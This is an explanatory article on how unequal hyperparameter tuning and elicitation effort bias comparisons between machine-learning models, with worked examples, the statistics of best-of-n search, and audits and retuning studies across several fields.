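# Unequal tuning effort as a confound in comparing AI models for safety decisions

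## What is tuning, and when is it unequal?

Unequal tuning effort biases comparisons between AI models. It occurs when someone works hard on the settings, prompts, tools or computing budget of one model, puts less work into the other, and credits the whole difference in test scores to the models themselves. *Ten ways to fool the masses with machine learning* (2019), a guide to bad practice, describes the usual form, in which researchers search for the best configuration of their own method and run its rivals on default settings. In research, this makes a method look better than it is. The stakes are higher when a company deciding on a release, a legislature drafting an exemption or a government agency assessing a danger compares a model with another, called the reference model, because the decision may then depend partly on how much effort went into tuning each one.

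### Training, settings and baselines

A machine-learning model consists of numbers, called parameters, and a structure that turns an input into an output. Training sets the parameters by repeatedly measuring how far the model's predictions on examples are from the right answers and adjusting the parameters slightly. Hyperparameters are choices that must be made before training starts and that training does not itself learn. One example in Google's *Machine Learning Glossary* is the learning rate, which controls how strongly each step changes the parameters. Training takes too long if the rate is too low, and the model often never settles if it is too high. An engineer might train once at 0.01, decide that this was too high, and train again at 0.003.

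Tuning is the search for the settings under which a model performs best. The tuning budget is the number of configurations tried, or the computing, money or labour used to try them.

A model can do well on the examples it was trained on and badly on new ones, so researchers divide their data into three parts. They fit the parameters on the training set. They compare configurations on the validation set, as often as they like. They hold back the test set until the end, then use it to compute the score they publish. A benchmark is a test set with an agreed scoring rule that many groups use to compare their models.

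A score of 71% means little alone, so researchers compare a new method with a baseline, an older or simpler method tested on the same data, and claim progress if the new one performs better. A fair comparison is difficult because no one setting suits every model. Google's *A scientific approach to improving model performance*, a guide to tuning, describes an engineer testing whether extra layers in a neural network reduce its errors. The learning rate is a "nuisance" hyperparameter here. The experiment isn't about it, but its best value generally depends on the network's design, so the engineer has to retune it for each number of layers to make the comparison fair.

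Giving two candidates identical settings therefore does not treat them equally. Two common training algorithms, Nesterov momentum and Adam, both have a setting called the learning rate, but the values that work well typically differ between them by several orders of magnitude. Using the same value for both would put one of them at a serious disadvantage. Google's guide recommends running a separate search for each candidate and comparing the best result from each. On a fixed budget, the more nuisance settings an engineer tunes, the less thorough the search for each candidate becomes, so the guide advises fixing some of them and accepting that the conclusion may not hold at other values.

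Researchers often tune a new method but not the baseline they compare it with. In *Are We Learning Yet?* (2021), Liao, Taori and colleagues reviewed 107 survey papers on evaluation from across machine learning and found the same failures in many fields, including baselines tuned less carefully than the new methods. *Tune It or Don't Use It* (2021) describes how this happened in image classification with small datasets. Researchers tuned their new methods to a near-optimal result but trained the baseline with default settings that had proved useful on large datasets, not small ones. A retuning study gives baselines and newer methods the same careful tuning and then compares them again.

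### Tuning a model that has finished training

A language model's parameters are fixed after training, but its test score still depends on choices the tester makes, and making those choices well is also tuning. The tester writes the prompt and may also choose a scaffold (sometimes called a harness), the software that gives the model tools, manages its memory and controls when it stops. Many models have a reasoning setting, which controls how much intermediate working they produce before they answer. Every attempt also has a token budget, which limits how much text the model may read and write, measured in tokens (words or pieces of words).

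Elicitation is the work of bringing out what a trained model can do. The AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* describes how the British government's AI testers do this. They write prompts that encourage the model to break a task into parts, give it a command line or internet access, generate several answers and keep the best, or have several copies of the model criticise one another. The institute cites research that estimates these methods can improve performance as much as using five to twenty times more computing in training. A tester who fully elicits one model but only asks another the question could therefore create a performance gap as large as the one between two generations of model.

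Measured safety also depends on test conditions. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) reports that changing the question format, on otherwise identical items, shifted safety scores by about 5 to 20 percentage points. One of the three scaffolds tested lowered scores by 7.3 points. These effects give an idea of how much unequal test conditions could shift a comparison between models, though they are not in themselves evidence that anyone favoured one model over another.

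*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) applies the three-way data split to finished models. It was published by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are nine countries and the European Union. The network advises testers to set aside two to five questions for exploration, use 70–80% of the items to try out prompts and settings, and keep the remaining 20–30% for the final score. The percentages are a rule of thumb and matter less than keeping the sets separate. A tester who adjusts the prompt on the same questions that produce the published score may fit the prompt to those questions, so elicitation can overstate a model's ability as well as understate it.

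The network draws a useful distinction between scoring and generation when comparing models. Testers should always score every model's answers by the same rules, but whether every model should get the same prompt depends on the question. If a tester wants to know how two models respond to a particular prompt, the prompt has to stay fixed. If the tester wants to know what each model is capable of, they learn little about a model from a prompt that suits it badly, just as they would learn little about two training algorithms by running both at the same learning rate. Testers go wrong when they use results from the first kind of test to judge what models are capable of. They have no settled convention to follow. In January 2026, the US standards agency NIST introduced its draft guidance in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* and wrote that consistent practices were "only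 beginning to emerge".

### The measured gap

A confound is a factor that varies with the supposed cause and separately affects the outcome. Warm weather, for example, increases both burglaries and ice-cream sales, so they rise together even though neither causes the other. In a model comparison, the supposed cause is the choice of model and the outcome is the score. Tuning effort raises the score of whichever model receives it, so if one model received more, the comparison combines the effect of the model with the effect of the extra tuning.

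A little notation separates them. Write S_A(e) for the score that model A reaches, on average, when it receives effort e, and S_B(e) for the same thing with model B. Suppose A in fact received effort e_A and B received e_B. For any common level of effort e,

S_A(e_A) − S_B(e_B) = [S_A(e) − S_B(e)] + [S_A(e_A) − S_A(e)] − [S_B(e_B) − S_B(e)]

The left side is the measured gap. The first bracket on the right is the gap at equal effort, which most readers assume they are seeing. The second bracket is what A gained or lost because its effort differed from e, and the third is the same for B. The equation holds however the models behave, because the added terms cancel.

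Here is an example with invented scores, in percent, where effort means the number of configurations the tester tried.

| Configurations tried | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 52 |
| 10 | 58 | 60 |
| 50 | 64 | 63 |

The tester tries fifty configurations for A, tests B without tuning, and reports scores of 64 for A and 52 for B, a 12-point lead for A. With ten configurations each, A would have scored 58 and B 60, a 2-point lead for B. Compared with that equal effort, A gained 6 points from extra tuning and B lost 8 from having none, so the gap in A's favor went from −2 to −2 + 6 + 8 = 12.

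At fifty configurations each, though, A leads by 1. The true gap therefore depends on how much tuning both models get, and a fair comparison has to specify that amount. A also responds better to tuning than B does. This is a real property of A, and the equation correctly keeps it in the first bracket. Bias arises only when the two models get different amounts of tuning.

The tester has only two numbers, 64 and 52, and can't calculate the rest of the table from them. Someone has to go back and tune B, which is why most of the evidence on unequal tuning comes from people who reran other people's comparisons.

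Effort is also harder to equalise than it looks in a table. In *Black Magic in Deep Learning* (2020), 31 people with different amounts of experience tuned the hyperparameters of the same neural network. The more experienced participants reached better final performance and on average used fewer resources, while those with no experience searched more or less at random. Fifty configurations from an expert and fifty from a beginner are therefore not the same e, even though the computing may cost the same. The problem is worse for a finished model, because e includes the prompt, the scaffold, the tokens and the tester's familiarity with that particular model.

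Another weakness of percentage points is that their meaning changes along the scale. Going from 90% to 95% halves the failures, while going from 50% to 55% removes a tenth of them. Analysts who need to add and subtract score differences often convert scores to log-odds, the natural logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. On that scale, the step from 90% to 95% is 0.75 and the one from 50% to 55% is 0.20. The equation for the measured gap holds on either scale.

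### Noise, leaked questions and favourable benchmarks

Other faults can also make one model wrongly appear better than another. People often lump these faults together with unequal tuning, but they need different remedies. *REFORMS* (Kapoor, Cantrell and colleagues, 2023), a 32-item checklist for scientists who use machine learning, covers tuning and weak baselines in its modelling module, leaked test data in a second module, and uncertainty in a third.

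Random variation is the most familiar. If an engineer trains the same network twice from different random starting values, or a tester puts the same question to a language model twice, the results can differ. Small test sets make this worse. Suppose a benchmark has 200 questions and the tester keeps a quarter of them for the final score. A model that gets about half of those 50 right has a standard error of roughly 7 percentage points, and the difference between two such models, if their errors are independent, has one of about 10. The invented 12-point lead could be luck. Statisticians have good tools for this: NIST tried one family of statistical models on the scores of 22 leading language models, partly to separate the sources of variation and to estimate how hard each question was. More questions and more repeats shrink the noise. They leave unequal tuning exactly where it was. After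 a thousand repeats the tester would know, very precisely, that A with fifty configurations beats B with one. (The two faults do meet when a tester keeps the best of many noisy trials, which turns luck into bias.)

Contamination means that the test questions, or something close to them, reached the model before the test. Liao and colleagues cite a check of CIFAR-100, a standard set of small images, in which 10% of the test images had duplicates in the training set. Once the checkers removed the duplicates, performance fell by as much as 14% in relative terms. Contamination can also be less direct. *BAITBENCH* (2026) notes that filters that look for exact matches miss paraphrased questions, and that a model can be exposed to a benchmark through other datasets derived from it. In the notation above, contamination raises S_A at every level of effort, so equal tuning does not remove its effect.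 PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reports that NIST has started a testing programme that keeps the test data hidden from developers. Hidden questions are a good defence against leaks, but they do not stop a tester from giving one model a better scaffold.

The line between contamination and tuning is not always sharp. A developer who keeps submitting new versions to the same test set learns something about it from every score, without seeing a single question. Even so, Liao and colleagues found that a decade of such reuse had caused little or no overfitting on several well-known benchmarks, most of them for classification. Training data can also blur the line. *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks* compares language models to students who have prepared for an exam to different degrees. A worse model may score higher because it trained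 on more material resembling the test, even if no question leaked. The essay proposes giving every model the same further training on relevant material before the test, which is a form of equal tuning applied to the parameters.

Benchmark selection happens at a different point, when a developer runs a model on a dozen benchmarks and publishes only the five on which it wins. Even if each of those five comparisons is fair, with equal effort on both sides, ample repeats and no leaks, the overall impression is still wrong. The selection changes S itself, because each benchmark has its own scores and its own gap. The harm depends on whether rankings carry over from one benchmark to the next. According to *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, rankings of 2010s image classifiers mostly did, even when their accuracies did not. Language model rankings that combine many different tasks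 are less stable, and adding a few weak models to the list can change the order at the top.

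## How does unequal tuning arise, and how does it create a false difference?

The more configurations of a model a tester tries, the higher the best score tends to be. If testers report only the best score, two identical models can look different just because one was tested in more configurations. If a model's scores across configurations are normally distributed, the best of n independent trials exceeds the mean, on average, by a number of standard deviations that depends only on n.

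| Trials | Expected best, in standard deviations above the average | Expected best for a model that averages 60 with a standard deviation of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 60.0 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 62.3 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 63.7 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 64.5 |

If one of two copies of the model in the right-hand column gets 50 trials and the other gets one, the expected gap is about 4.5 points, all of it from tuning. The tuned copy will also win almost every time. All 51 scores come from the same distribution, so each is equally likely to be the highest, and the untuned copy wins, on average, once in 51 comparisons.

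Most of the gain comes early. Going from one trial to five adds 1.16 standard deviations, slightly more than going from five to fifty (1.09). A baseline tuned with a few trials is therefore at much less of a disadvantage than an untuned one, even against a rival with ten times as many trials.

Real scores don't follow the bell curve exactly. The experimenters in *Black Magic in Deep Learning* trained their network under 320 random settings and got an average accuracy of 41.8% with a standard deviation of 24.3 points. On a bell curve, the best of 100 such trials would average about 103%, which is impossible. Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019), in *Show Your Work*, derived a formula that doesn't assume any particular shape. Let V be the score from one randomly chosen configuration. The best of n scores is at most v only if all n of them are, and because the trials are independent, the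 chance of that is P(V ≤ v) multiplied by itself n times. Subtract the chance that the best score falls strictly below v, and what remains is the chance that it equals v. Averaging over all possible scores gives

E[best of n] = Σ v · [P(V ≤ v)ⁿ − P(V < v)ⁿ]

A researcher can estimate P(V ≤ v) as the share of completed trials that scored v or less, so the formula needs no extra training runs. If five trials scored 50, 54, 56, 58 and 62, the expected score is 56, their average, for a budget of one trial and 58.2 for a budget of two.

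*Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* (Tang, Lee and colleagues, 2020) proved that this estimate is slightly too low. The original formula draws from the recorded trials with replacement, so the same trial can be drawn twice. Averaging only over pairs of different trials gives 58.8 in the example. For a budget of five, the correct answer is 62, the best recorded score, but the original formula gives 60.5. In a simulation based on real tuning results, with 25 recorded trials, the bias was large enough that the original formula ranked two text classifiers in the wrong order for budgets of 20 to 25. The formula is safest when the number of recorded trials is much larger than the budget.

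### Rankings that change with the budget

Models differ in how much their scores vary across settings, so they gain different amounts from the same number of trials. Suppose model A averages 60 with a standard deviation of 1, and model B averages 57 with a standard deviation of 3. With ten trials each, the expected best score is about 1.5 standard deviations above the average, which is about 61.5 for both models. With fifty trials each, it is about 2.25 standard deviations above the average, and B leads by 1.5 points.

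Dodge and colleagues found this pattern when they compared logistic regression, a simple statistical classifier, with a convolutional neural network on a task that sorts sentences into five grades of sentiment. They ran 50 random trials for each model. Logistic regression had higher expected accuracy for budgets of up to about ten trials, and the neural network had higher expected accuracy for larger budgets. The best logistic regression configuration reached 39.8% accuracy, and the best neural network configuration reached 40.5%. Two research groups with different budgets could have published opposite rankings without either making a mistake.

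Equal numbers of trials didn't mean equal computing time, either. Training the logistic regression took about 1.6 seconds on an ordinary processor, while the neural network took 39 seconds on a graphics card. Dodge and colleagues measured budgets in time when they compared three ways of representing words in another classifier, and the best method changed twice as the budget grew. The oldest method did best with less than two hours of tuning. A newer one that kept its pretrained component fixed did best between roughly six hours and a day, and a version that also adjusted that component did best at ten days.

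They conclude that there may be no simple way to make such a comparison fair. The two models have different settings to search, and years of experience with a popular model may already have narrowed its ranges to good values. Nobody counts that earlier tuning, so an old baseline can also have an advantage. They offer a rule for interpreting results when budgets differ. A win by the model with the smaller budget stands, because more tuning would only help it further, but if the model with the larger budget wins, the reader can't tell whether the model or the budget was responsible.

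### Luck and better settings

Some of the gain from tuning is luck. A configuration may score highest because it happens to suit the validation questions or started from good random values. The rest comes from settings that really are better.

Write σ_s for the standard deviation of the true differences between settings and σ_e for that of the noise. If both follow bell curves and are independent of each other, the share of the gain that survives on fresh data is

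σ_s² / (σ_s² + σ_e²)

In the example of the two identical copies, the total variance is 4 (the square of the 2-point standard deviation). If settings account for 3 of that and noise for 1, the 4.5-point gain consists of about 3.4 points from better settings and 1.1 from luck. Scoring the chosen configuration on fresh data removes the 1.1 points due to luck. The 3.4 points from unequal tuning remain, but they are not evidence that the tuned copy is the better model, since the other copy would have gained them too with the same effort.

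Luck in the random starting values is harder to remove. A network that started well may be better than others trained with the same settings, in which case it will also score better on fresh questions. Only retraining the network from new starting values removes the advantage. *Black Magic in Deep Learning* therefore took each participant's chosen settings, trained the network ten more times from different random starts, and scored it on 500 images not used in the tuning. As a result, the differences between participants mostly reflect the quality of their settings.

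### The search space can decide the winner

Before tuning starts, someone has to decide which settings to vary and within what limits. These choices define the search space and can matter as much as the number of trials.

Suppose good configurations make up 20% of a narrow search space and 2% of a broad one. Ten random trials have an 89% chance of finding at least one good configuration in the narrow space and an 18% chance in the broad one. But the narrow space may leave out the best settings, in which case the broad one gives better results once the budget is large enough. *Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms* (2023) describes a test of this with AdamW, a widely used training algorithm, using two search spaces, one entirely inside the other. Changing the space was enough to change the results, and either space might do better at any given budget.

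The effect is clearest for optimizers, the algorithms that adjust a network's parameters during training, because some of them contain others as special cases. The simplest, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), repeatedly moves the parameters a small step in the direction that reduces the error. Momentum adds a fraction of the previous step, so it is the same as SGD when that fraction is zero. Adam also divides each step by a running measure of how steep the error has recently been, plus a normally tiny constant, epsilon, that prevents division by zero. If epsilon is much larger than the running measure, Adam divides every step by nearly the same number. With the learning rate raised to match, it then behaves like momentum.

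With enough tuning, then, Adam can't do worse than momentum, and momentum can't do worse than SGD. Yet in a well-known 2017 comparison by Wilson and colleagues, Adam did worse than SGD on every task. They had tuned the learning rate and its schedule but left Adam's other settings, including epsilon, at their defaults. Choi, Shallue and colleagues (2019), in *On Empirical Comparisons of Optimizers for Deep Learning*, repeated one of the experiments, on image classification. When they tuned only the initial learning rate, they got the original result. When they also tuned momentum and epsilon, all four optimizers reached nearly the same error. They then reran part of a 2019 benchmark in which only the learning rate had been tuned. In the original benchmark, Adam had lost to momentum on an image task, and SGD had slightly beaten both on a language model trained on *War and Peace*. With every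 setting tuned, Adam beat momentum and momentum beat SGD, in line with the mathematics.

Choi and colleagues found settings that let Adam match momentum using 10 to 100 trials per task, so the mathematics is relevant in practice. But the best values of epsilon were far from the default and ranged over ten orders of magnitude across only four tasks.

Some differences between the optimizers remained. On one language-modelling task, Adam needed only 60% as many training steps as momentum to reach the target error. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their own results depend on their search spaces. They chose these through preliminary experiments, starting from guesses based on experience, and say they can't easily quantify the effort involved.

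### The argument from "hyperparameter deception"

A statistical test doesn't solve the problem of unequal tuning. Cooper, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Hyperparameter Optimization Is Deceiving Us, and How to Stop It*, reran the same comparison from Wilson and colleagues with two search spaces. Adam did worse than SGD when its epsilon was left at the default, and about as well when epsilon was tuned. They point out that a result can be statistically significant and still depend entirely on the choice of search space. A significance test accounts for randomness that has a probability distribution, such as the variation between training runs. Researchers don't draw their search spaces from a distribution, so the test can't account for that choice.

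Cooper and colleagues use modal logic, the logic of what is possible and what is necessary. They imagine a demon, borrowed from Descartes, that wants to mislead a reader about two algorithms and has limited computing time. It can pick any permitted search space and any random seed, run as many searches as it has time for, and delete the records it doesn't like. Suppose the demon could make the reader conclude that SGD beats Adam, but could just as well have made the reader conclude the opposite. Then the reader's belief depends on the demon's choices, so the reader doesn't know that SGD beats Adam, even if it does.

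The demon is only a worst case. A well-meaning researcher who picks a search space out of habit can end up with the same misleading records. A way of drawing conclusions is safe from deception within time t if

not (◇ₜ Bp and ◇ₜ B¬p)

where ◇ₜ means "the demon can bring it about within time t", B means "the reader concludes that", and ¬ means "not".

This condition can always be met in principle. Imagine a cautious reader who concludes p only if the evidence supports p and the demon could not, within time t, have led an ordinary reader to conclude "not p". To lead the cautious reader to "not p", the demon would have to be able to lead an ordinary reader there too. But if it can do that, the cautious reader will never conclude p, so the demon cannot push the cautious reader to either conclusion at will.

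Nobody can check every search a demon might run, so Cooper and colleagues also give a practical version. The researcher runs many random trials, splits them into groups, and draws a conclusion only if every group supports it. They prove that this works against an adversary with much more computing time, as long as the permitted search spaces don't differ too much. They also tried a looser version on SGD and Adam, drawing 10,000 random subsets of their trials and counting how many supported each conclusion. About 79% of the subsets supported the conclusion that SGD was not better than Adam. A reader who requires 75% agreement would accept that conclusion, but one who requires 80% would not draw any conclusion.

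Cooper and colleagues guarantee only consistency, not that the conclusion is true. Much also depends on which settings the demon is permitted to use. A demon that could use absurd settings could make any algorithm fail, so someone has to decide which search spaces are reasonable, which the logic doesn't determine. In their own experiment, they first ran a coarse search and settled on values of epsilon between 10¹⁰ and 10¹², at least eighteen orders of magnitude above the usual default. Few researchers would have called that range reasonable in advance. Still, the argument gives good reason to expect anyone who reports a win to show that a different but defensible search space would not have reversed it.

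### Why the effort ends up unequal

Unequal tuning can arise without bad faith, because a researcher has a strong reason to keep tuning a new method that loses to the baseline, but little reason to keep tuning the baseline once the new method wins. In *The Neural Hype and Comparisons Against Weak Baselines* (2018), Lin makes this point about research on search engines, where a paper usually needs a "win" to get published and "a carefully-tuned baseline only reduces the 'amount of winning'". Lin suspects confirmation bias and says he isn't accusing anyone of misconduct.

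Lin gives an example from a recent paper at a leading conference. The paper's best neural ranking model scored 0.297 on average precision, which measures how near the top a system places the relevant documents. A well-established non-neural method scored 0.287. Lin built that method on a slightly better base model, tuned it carefully, and also got 0.297, though the neural model kept a small lead on a second measure. The example can't show how common the problem is, because it covers a single test collection and Lin, who already believed in the problem, picked the paper to illustrate it.

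Researchers also know their own method better than anyone else's. Schlotthauer, Kroos and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-Training LLMs on a budget*, call this a "familiarity advantage" and speculate that it may explain some contradictory results on optimizers for language models. The inventors of the Lion optimizer reported that it beat AdamW. The inventors of Sophia found that AdamW was slightly better than Lion and that Sophia was better than both. The two teams trained models of different sizes, which could also explain the disagreement. Schlotthauer and colleagues, who invented none of the three optimizers, searched a grid of 365 configurations on small models for each pairing of optimizer and network design, then used the best settings to train models with 2.7 billion parameters. The three optimizers performed similarly. Sophia had the lowest prediction error, Lion trained fastest, and AdamW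 produced the best benchmark scores.

Other baselines run on settings chosen for a different purpose. Choi and colleagues list more than a dozen papers that compared new optimizers with Adam or a close variant without tuning epsilon, and several of those papers didn't report its value. A baseline's settings may also come from the paper that introduced it, where they were tuned on different data.

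Inherited settings aren't always bad. Weerts, Müller and Vanschoren (2020), in *Importance of Tuning Hyperparameters of Machine Learning Algorithms*, tested two older kinds of classifier on 59 datasets. For some hyperparameters, a fixed default did about as well as tuning, and sometimes it did better than a random search with few trials, probably because fixing one setting leaves more trials for the others. But these defaults were unusually good and already reflected a lot of tuning, because Weerts and colleagues based each one on the settings that had performed best on the other datasets. They also still tuned all the remaining hyperparameters.

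The skill of the person doing the tuning also matters. In *Black Magic in Deep Learning*, 31 participants each had two hours to tune the same 15 hyperparameters, on identical hardware and with identical random seeds, and together they tried 463 configurations. Participants with more months of experience tended to reach higher final accuracy, with a rank correlation of 0.60 (1 would mean the two rankings match perfectly). Even among experts, defined as people with more than nine months of experience, accuracy could differ by 5%. Most participants with some experience started from the default values for the optional settings and adjusted from there, whereas novices changed them straight away. Everyone who started from the defaults finished above 50% accuracy. However, the study covers only one network and one small image dataset, and months of experience are a crude measure of skill.

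### How little papers disclose

Readers could allow for unequal tuning if papers reported it, but most don't. Dodge and colleagues checked 50 randomly chosen papers from EMNLP 2018, a leading conference on language processing. Of these, 74% gave at least some of the best settings, but only 10% gave the number of trials and only 8% gave the limits of the search. Without the number of trials, a reader can't place the result on a curve of expected performance against budget.

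In *Investigating Reproducibility in Deep Learning-Based Software Fault Prediction*, Mukhtar, Jannach and Wotawa (2024) reviewed 56 papers on using deep learning to find faults in programs, all published at top software-engineering conferences between 2019 and 2022. They looked at baselines separately.

| What the paper reports | For the proposed model | For the baselines |
|---|---|---|
| Any discussion of tuning | 73% | 22% |
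| The ranges searched | 25% | 6% |
| The best settings found | 7% | 0% |

Seventy-eight percent of the papers gave no information on tuning the baselines. Thirty-six papers had a working code repository, but three quarters of those repositories lacked the code for the baselines.

Mukhtar and colleagues acknowledge that authors who don't report tuning their baselines may still have tuned them. But tuning several deep-learning baselines on several datasets can take days or weeks, and they find it surprising that anyone would do that much work without mentioning it. They think some authors may have tuned their own model extensively and the others much less. The audit can't show how often this happened or how much it changed the scores, because that would require rerunning the comparisons.

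### Audits that reran the comparisons

Ferrari Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach (2019), in *Are We Really Making Much Progress?*, did this for recommender systems, the software that suggests films or products to users. They collected 18 neural-network methods published at leading conferences between 2015 and 2018, but could reproduce only seven, even after asking the authors for any code or data that wasn't public. They then tuned simple methods, such as recommending what similar users had liked, by trying 35 configurations of each, and compared them with the seven neural methods run with their published settings.

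Six of the seven neural methods often lost to the simple ones. One of them, Collaborative Memory Networks, wasn't the best method on any of its three original datasets. On one of these, recommending the same most popular items to everyone put the right item in the top five 54% of the time, compared with 42% for the neural method. The seventh method clearly beat the simple ones but didn't consistently beat a well-tuned linear model. A larger follow-up, *A Troubling Analysis of Reproducibility and Progress in Recommender Systems Research* (2019), reported that simple methods could outperform 11 of 12 reproducible neural approaches.

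Ferrari Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach call the result "phantom progress" and attribute it mainly to poorly chosen and poorly tuned baselines. Some papers gave no information on baseline tuning, and one reused the settings of two baselines from an earlier paper. There were also other faults. The code for two of the methods used the test set to choose the length of training, which can make a lucky score look like a real gain. Another method had a large lead on a data split that didn't look random, and the lead vanished when the auditors made their own split. Unequal tuning is therefore only part of the explanation, and nobody knows how the 11 methods that the auditors couldn't reproduce would have done.

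A weak baseline can also distort later papers. One of the seven methods, Neural Collaborative Filtering, had become a standard baseline for newer neural methods, although the audit found that simple methods beat it on one dataset and a linear model beat it on the other. A new method could therefore beat it and still be worse than older techniques.

The more recent audit, McGreivy and Hakim's *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning* (2024), covers physics research in which neural networks are trained to try to solve the equations for moving fluids faster than standard numerical methods do. McGreivy and Hakim found 76 papers that claimed to beat a standard method and judged that 60 of them (79%) had used a weak baseline.

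McGreivy and Hakim applied two rules. The first required comparisons at equal accuracy or equal running time. A standard solver can run much faster if its user accepts a coarser answer, but many papers compared a fast, approximate neural network with a solver set to high precision. This is a clear case of unequal tuning, because the researchers had adjusted only one side for speed. McGreivy and Hakim point out that such a comparison could make a method appear orders of magnitude faster than itself. The second rule required the baseline to be an efficient method for the problem, which concerns the choice of baseline more than its tuning. The 79% figure includes violations of either rule, so it isn't an estimate of unequal tuning alone.

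McGreivy and Hakim then repeated ten of the comparisons with stronger baselines, and in seven of them the standard method won. One neural solver went from 12 times faster than its baseline to at least 35 times slower. Another was still faster, but its speed-up fell from a thousandfold to sevenfold. They mostly chose highly cited papers on simpler problems, so the ten weren't a random sample. Across all 76 papers, those with fair baselines tended to claim smaller improvements.

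They attribute much of this to the incentives that Lin describes, but also to a lack of expertise. Choosing a good numerical method for a particular equation is hard even for specialists, which many machine-learning researchers are not. Selective reporting makes the published record look better still. In a random sample of papers from the field, 232 had abstracts that mentioned experimental results. Of those, 220 mentioned only positive results, and none mentioned only negative ones.

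## What happened when image-model baselines were retuned?

Between 2017 and 2021, five research groups published retuning studies of image models. They found smaller differences between models than the literature had suggested, but the differences rarely disappeared.

In *Are GANs Created Equal?*, Lucic, Kurach and colleagues (2017) studied generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which one network generates artificial images while another tries to tell them from real ones. Researchers had invented many variants but didn't agree on which was best. Lucic and colleagues tried 100 random configurations of each of seven variants on each of four datasets, then retrained the best configuration 50 times from different random starts. Repeating these experiments would take a single graphics processor almost seven years.

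Lucic and colleagues scored the variants by how far the statistics of the generated images were from those of real ones, so lower is better. No variant scored best on every dataset. WGAN GP scored 30.0 on celebrity faces, where an original variant called NS GAN scored 55.0, but on handwritten digits it scored 20.3 and NS GAN 6.8. They suggest that improvements may come more from computing and tuning than from new algorithms, and say they found no evidence that any variant consistently beats NS GAN. Their averages qualify that slightly, since another variant, WGAN, beat NS GAN on three datasets and practically tied with it on the fourth. They used one network design for almost everything and warn that larger networks might show larger differences.

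*A Metric Learning Reality Check* (Musgrave, Belongie and Lim, 2020) compared retuned results with the gains that papers had claimed. In metric learning, a network learns to place similar images close together, so that a user can search for pictures of the same bird or product. Much of the research is on new loss functions, the formulas that measure the network's error during training. The two classic loss functions date from 2006. The contrastive loss pulls matching pairs of images together and pushes other pairs apart. The triplet loss takes an image, a match and a non-match, and requires the match to be closer to the image than the non-match is, by a set margin.

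Many papers claimed relative improvements of more than 100% over the contrastive loss and nearly 50% over the triplet loss. Musgrave and colleagues tuned 14 methods, including these two losses. Each method got 50 rounds of Bayesian optimisation, which uses earlier results to choose the next settings to try. They scored every round by four-fold cross-validation, each time training on three quarters of the training classes and validating on the remaining quarter. They then did ten final runs with the best settings. The table shows how often a test image's nearest neighbour belonged to the same class.

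| Dataset | Contrastive loss (%) | Best newer method (%) | Surviving gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 68.1 | 67.7 | −0.4 |
| Cars | 81.8 | 85.5 | 3.7 |
| Products | 73.1 | 76.2 | 3.1 |

The largest gain over the contrastive loss after retuning is therefore under 5% in relative terms, even when picking the best of twelve newer methods on each dataset. The best newer methods still beat the triplet loss by 3.5 to 6.4 points.

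Some of the low baseline scores seem to come from a 2016 paper that implemented both losses poorly. From a batch of 32 images, its code would have used only 16 of the 496 possible pairs. It also set the triplet margin to 1, when the best value is around 0.1. Most later papers copied the low scores instead of rerunning the baselines. Apart from tuning, some papers also used a stronger network than the methods they compared against, and most chose their settings by looking at test scores.

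The retuning wasn't perfectly even either. Musgrave and colleagues trained with 32 images at a time, and one newer loss, FastAP, came last on the bird dataset. When they trained with 256 images at a time, FastAP performed about as well as the rest.

In domain generalisation, even less of the advantage survived retuning. A model trains on several kinds of image, such as photographs and cartoons, and must recognise the same objects in a kind it has never seen, such as sketches. The baseline is plain training, which pools all the training images and minimises the total error. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, compared plain training with eight specialised algorithms on seven datasets. They tried 20 random configurations of each algorithm for every choice of unseen domain and ran the whole study three times with fresh random choices, training 45,900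 networks in all. Plain training averaged 67.0% accuracy, the best specialised algorithm 67.2% and the worst 65.5%.

Those averages depend on which images the researchers use to choose the settings. In one dataset, made up of coloured digits, the link between image and label changes from domain to domain. When the settings were chosen using validation images from the training domains, a specialised algorithm called IRM scored 51.8% and plain training scored 52.0%. With validation images from the test domain, IRM scored 70.2% and plain training 58.5%. A researcher who tuned both on test-domain images could report a lead of nearly 12 points, but a user with no labelled images from the new domain couldn't reproduce it.

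### A worked example from small datasets

*Tune It or Don't Use It*, by Brigato, Barz and colleagues, studied classifiers that learn from few images, typically 50 per class. It compared an ordinary network trained with cross-entropy, the standard loss for classification, with eight specialised methods published between 2017 and 2021. The paper compares published and retuned scores for both the ordinary network and the specialised methods, so readers can see where a false lead came from.

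For every method, the researchers tuned the learning rate, the batch size (how many images the network processes before each adjustment), the weight decay (which keeps parameters small, making the network less likely to memorise its training images) and any settings specific to that method. They ran 100 or 250 trials per dataset for each method, stopping weak trials early, and then did ten final runs.

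With 500 training images in ten classes, the baseline reached about 46% accuracy with a typical learning rate and weight decay, and about 58% with the best combination of the two. A small dataset apparently needs much stronger weight decay than a large one.

The original papers for three of the specialised methods used set-ups similar enough to allow a comparison. The first two used small photographs from CIFAR-10, and the third used ImageNet, which has a thousand classes. The published leads are approximate because Brigato and colleagues give only rounded differences for the specialised methods.

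| Specialised method | Baseline, published → retuned (%) | Change in the method's own score | Its lead, published | Its lead, retuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Hybrid Networks | 46.5 → 58.2 | about −0.5 | about +8 | −4.0 |
| Harmonic Networks | 52.2 → 58.2 | about −2 | about +6 | −1.7 |
| Full Convolution | 26.4 → 45.0 | about +5 | about +5 | −8.4 |

After retuning, all three methods went from leading their baselines to trailing them, with swings of about 8 to 14 points. For Deep Hybrid Networks, nearly the whole swing came from the baseline's improvement. The method itself barely improved, as one would expect if its inventors had already tuned it well. Full Convolution gained from retuning, but its baseline gained almost four times as much.

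The original papers used different random samples of images and different training procedures, so tuning does not account for all of each swing. But Brigato and colleagues used a version of CIFAR-10 whose test set is slightly harder because it no longer contains duplicates of training images, so their figures may understate how much the baseline gained.

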